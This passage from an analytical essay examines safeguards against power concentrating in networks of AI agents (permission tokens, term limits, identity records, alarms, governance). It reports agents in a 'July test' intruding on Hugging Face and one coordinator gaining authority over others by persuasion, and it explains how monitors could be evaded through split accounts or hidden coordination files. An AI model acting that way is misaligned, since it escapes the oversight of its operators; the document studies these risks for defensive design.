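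A depth limit can create the kind of hub that a load limit is supposed to prevent. A coordinator can lead 30 agents through five direct subordinates if two levels are allowed, but with only one level, all 30 report directly to it. The coordinator in the earlier queue example could support at most 11 workers, so 30 would overwhelm it.

Shorter chains may preserve information better. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then answer factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the rate of loss were constant, the share would be about 85% after two rewrites and 76% after four. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and rewriting an article in a humorous tone isn't much like delegating a task, so these figures aren't enough to set a limit on chain length.

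*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes "liability firebreaks" instead of a fixed limit. At a set point in the chain, an agent must either accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. With five children per agent and a firebreak after the second level, up to 25 agents could ask the same person for approval. Each approval would permit another 30 agents if it covered two more levels.

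### Permissions that shrink along the chain

A deep hierarchy is less dangerous if its members can do little. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent delegating part of a task should pass on only the rights needed for that part, by issuing a token that allows, for example, reading one project folder and nothing else. Agents further down could add restrictions to the token but not remove any. Separate rules would determine which rights an agent may pass on, since an agent can be competent to use a right without being able to judge who else should have it.

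Current platforms enforce a weaker version. In Codex, the restrictions on a parent agent's working environment also apply to its children, and in OpenClaw children inherit their parent's tool policy. Under these rules a child can't do more than its parent, but it may be able to do as much. Operators can narrow the child's rights further. Anthropic gives the example of a document reviewer that can read and search files but not change them.

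Shared protocols had larger gaps when *Intelligent AI Delegation* came out in February 2026. MCP had no built-in way to give a caller only partial use of a tool, and A2A had no standard place to attach proof that an agent had done the work. *AESP* (2026), a proposed economic protocol for agents, assigns a mechanism to each part of the delegation paper's framework. That makes the ideas easier to test but doesn't show that they work.

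An agent can collect a dangerous combination of permissions even if each one is narrow. If one client lets it read customer records and another lets it send email, it can email the records to anyone, although neither client intended that. Narrow permissions also don't prevent an agent from gaining authority through persuasion. In the July test, PHASEONE-big assigned work to other agents without any formal rights over them. Making the software server read-only would have removed the agents' message board, but they might have found another channel.

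The main drawback is delay, because an agent that needs another right has to ask for it up the chain. To avoid this, operators may grant broad rights at the start, which defeats the purpose of restricting them.

### Short terms and a right to leave

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' formula implies that shorter lock-in periods make exploitation less attractive, but exploitation stayed common in their simulations even though exploited members always left. In practice, many members might not realize that they should leave. According to Baronchelli, people with the weaker agent in Project Deal rated their deals about as fair as everyone else did. They knew their own results but not what a stronger agent would have achieved. A right to leave would probably work better if a registry published typical prices and results for comparison.

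It also has to be practical to leave a provider or coordinator. Hammond and colleagues suggest minimum standards for interoperability so that users don't get stuck with one provider. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a standard format for saving partial work so that another agent can take over mid-task. It also proposes compensation for canceled tasks, to protect agents that have already started work, and rising fees for frequent re-delegation, to keep tasks from being passed repeatedly between barely qualified agents. Both measures would make it more expensive to leave a bad coordinator.

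Short terms would remove a coordinator even if nobody complained, but each successor would have to learn what its predecessor knew. If a coordinator reads 100,000 tokens an hour and its successor starts with a 20,000-token summary, hourly terms would increase the reading by 20% and ten-hour terms by 2%. The summary can also pass on mistakes, so rotation protects better against a coordinator that has accumulated too much power than against one that is wrong. PHASEONE-big, for example, inherited a false belief about the grader along with its predecessor's notes.

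### Records that lead back to a person

Anyone who wants to enforce a cap per owner or complain about an agent has to know whose agent it is. Hammond and colleagues propose agent IDs. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes that each agent would have a cryptographic identity and carry signed credentials about its past work, and that regulators could revoke those credentials.

Records are harder to get when work passes through several owners. If A hires B and B hires C, A may have no contract with C and no way to see its work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that B check C's work and send A a signed report. A would then monitor how well B supervises C. This suits A2A, where agents are opaque to each other, but A depends on B's honesty and skill unless a third party has certified how B checks the work.

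The July intrusion shows why such records would be useful. Hugging Face stopped the agents without knowing where they came from, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Perez on the Law of Stop* (2026). On current platforms, records mostly stay within one installation. OpenClaw, for example, records each new agent's role and scope of control when another agent starts it.

Identities don't reduce concentration by themselves, and the person named in a record may have had no real control. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain of delegation merely to absorb the blame. Hammond and colleagues explain that legal liability often depends on a failure to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user could have expected the harm, neither may be liable. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity,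 much like a company. That would be difficult for a network whose members have different owners and change from hour to hour.

Detailed records also expose what agents and their owners do. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could let an agent show that it has enough money without disclosing its budget. These proofs require extra computation. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good if only some users can afford strong verification.

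### Alarms and human review

Hammond and colleagues think AI systems could become more central to a network than anyone intended, partly through preferential attachment. They recommend tracking how central AI systems are and focusing monitoring on the most critical ones. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a system in which automated overseers would watch the market and a second automated layer could place temporary holds on accounts or transactions. Human experts would handle only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases.

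The early steps are automated for speed. In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US markets plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Financial markets now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. These are a working precedent for automatic holds, but they are triggered by prices, and nobody knows what value of the Gini coefficient or betweenness should stop a network of agents.

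An alarm based on inequality alone would go off too often to be useful. In the Pólya urn with 100 equally good agents, the Gini coefficient ends up between about 0.44 and 0.55 in 95% of runs, so an alarm set at 0.4 would go off for nearly every such network. Even with a much better alarm, most alerts could be false if dangerous networks are rare. If 10 of 1,000 networks are dangerous, and the alarm catches 90% of those but also goes off for 5% of the rest, it would produce 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones.

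Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which reviewers who get too many requests approve them without checking them properly. False alarms also do harm if the system freezes a hub before the alarm is checked, because every agent that depends on the hub has to wait. If a sudden drop in reputation automatically cancels an agent's permissions, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes, a rival could deliberately cause a freeze by reporting failures that never happened.

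An alarm also has to measure authority, because request counts can miss it. PHASEONE-big, the best-known coordinator in the July test, sent about 10% of assignments overall and close to 20% on its busiest day, so an alarm set at 25% would not have gone off.

### Split identities and hidden channels

Most of these constraints apply to accounts, but one owner can control many accounts. If one agent receives 50 requests and 50 other agents receive one each, the Gini coefficient is 0.48. If the busy agent's owner splits it into ten accounts with five requests each, the coefficient falls to 0.33 and the largest account's share drops from 50% to 5%. The owner still receives half the requests, but an alarm set to go off above 0.4 would no longer do so.

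Cryptographic identities don't stop one person from using many agents to get around a cap, because some types are designed for disposable agents and require no registration. *Virtual Agent Economies* therefore also proposes proof of personhood, which verifies that an account belongs to a unique human. One method scans people's irises, and another relies on links to people the system has already verified. A cap could then apply to each person, although someone could still pay others to register, and many people may refuse an eye scan.

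Hidden channels also weaken rules. If agents also coordinate through a shared file that the monitor can't see, the official log may show an even network while one agent directs the work in the file. A strict limit could encourage this, since agents that can't reach a capable coordinator through the approved channel have a reason to look for another channel. An operator can reduce the risk by restricting which files and services agents can write to, but that also blocks useful cooperation, such as the holds and vetoes that agents in the July test used to protect one another's files.

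### One visible coordinator or an even network

Concentration can make supervision easier. If 100 agents send all their messages through one coordinator, a supervisor can read them in one log and stop the work in one place. If each agent works directly with five others, the supervisor has to cover 250 links. The coordinator can also catch mistakes. In the star-shaped teams in *From Spark to Fire*, few of the workers' errors got past the coordinator.

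A supervisor who relies on a central coordinator will see a distorted picture if the coordinator is wrong or hides something. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also describes central coordinators as single points of failure and argues for decentralized markets where agents bid for work. It describes central registries as unlikely to scale, although companies already use private ones for their own agents. Neither arrangement is safer in general. Central coordination is attractive when a person can check the coordinator's decisions and stop it quickly, while a decentralized arrangement is attractive when a central coordinator's mistakes would be hard to notice or impossible to reverse.

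Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and wants to outlaw large swarms. Two levels with five children per agent would already exceed that number, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. A ban would rule out projects like OpenAI's recent use of roughly 10,000 agents on a longstanding math problem. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends small supervised pilots, for example on a university campus's energy grid. These could compare a central and a dispersed network on the same work, with and without a cap.

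Someone also has to control the rules themselves. Dochkina would let only humans change the most basic ones. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, look to historical political institutions for ways to divide proposing, reviewing and executing among agents. Baronchelli is concerned with networks that span several companies, where each owner has authorized its own agent's deals but nobody has authorized the prices and standard terms that emerge from all of them.

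The philosopher Thomas Hobbes proposed a single sovereign as the answer to disorder. Baronchelli thinks it more likely that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli prefers the model of markets, in which different institutions hold different powers. For agents, one body might run the registry, another keep the records and a third have the power to freeze payments. A hub that gained influence over the registry then couldn't also erase the evidence. But when a failure spreads within minutes, several institutions may take too long to agree on a response.

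A single authority can act quickly but bluntly. On June 12, 2026, the US government gave Anthropic ninety minutes to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in that time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog, the order was an export-control measure and Hugging Face relied on its own defenses in July, so neither case rested on a law made for governing AI.

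Existing law also has trouble with harm that no single participant causes. Legal Theory Blog's *Booth on the Algorithmic Crowd* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article on automated trading in the UK and the EU. According to the abstract, the law can reach individual firms and lets trading venues respond to effects they can see, but it doesn't clearly cover a crowd of lawful systems whose combined effect appears only later.

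The largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House in September 2026 that leaves audits to their own boards. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that it provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. If a hub came to serve agents from several of these companies, the commitment wouldn't require any of them to report this to an outside body.
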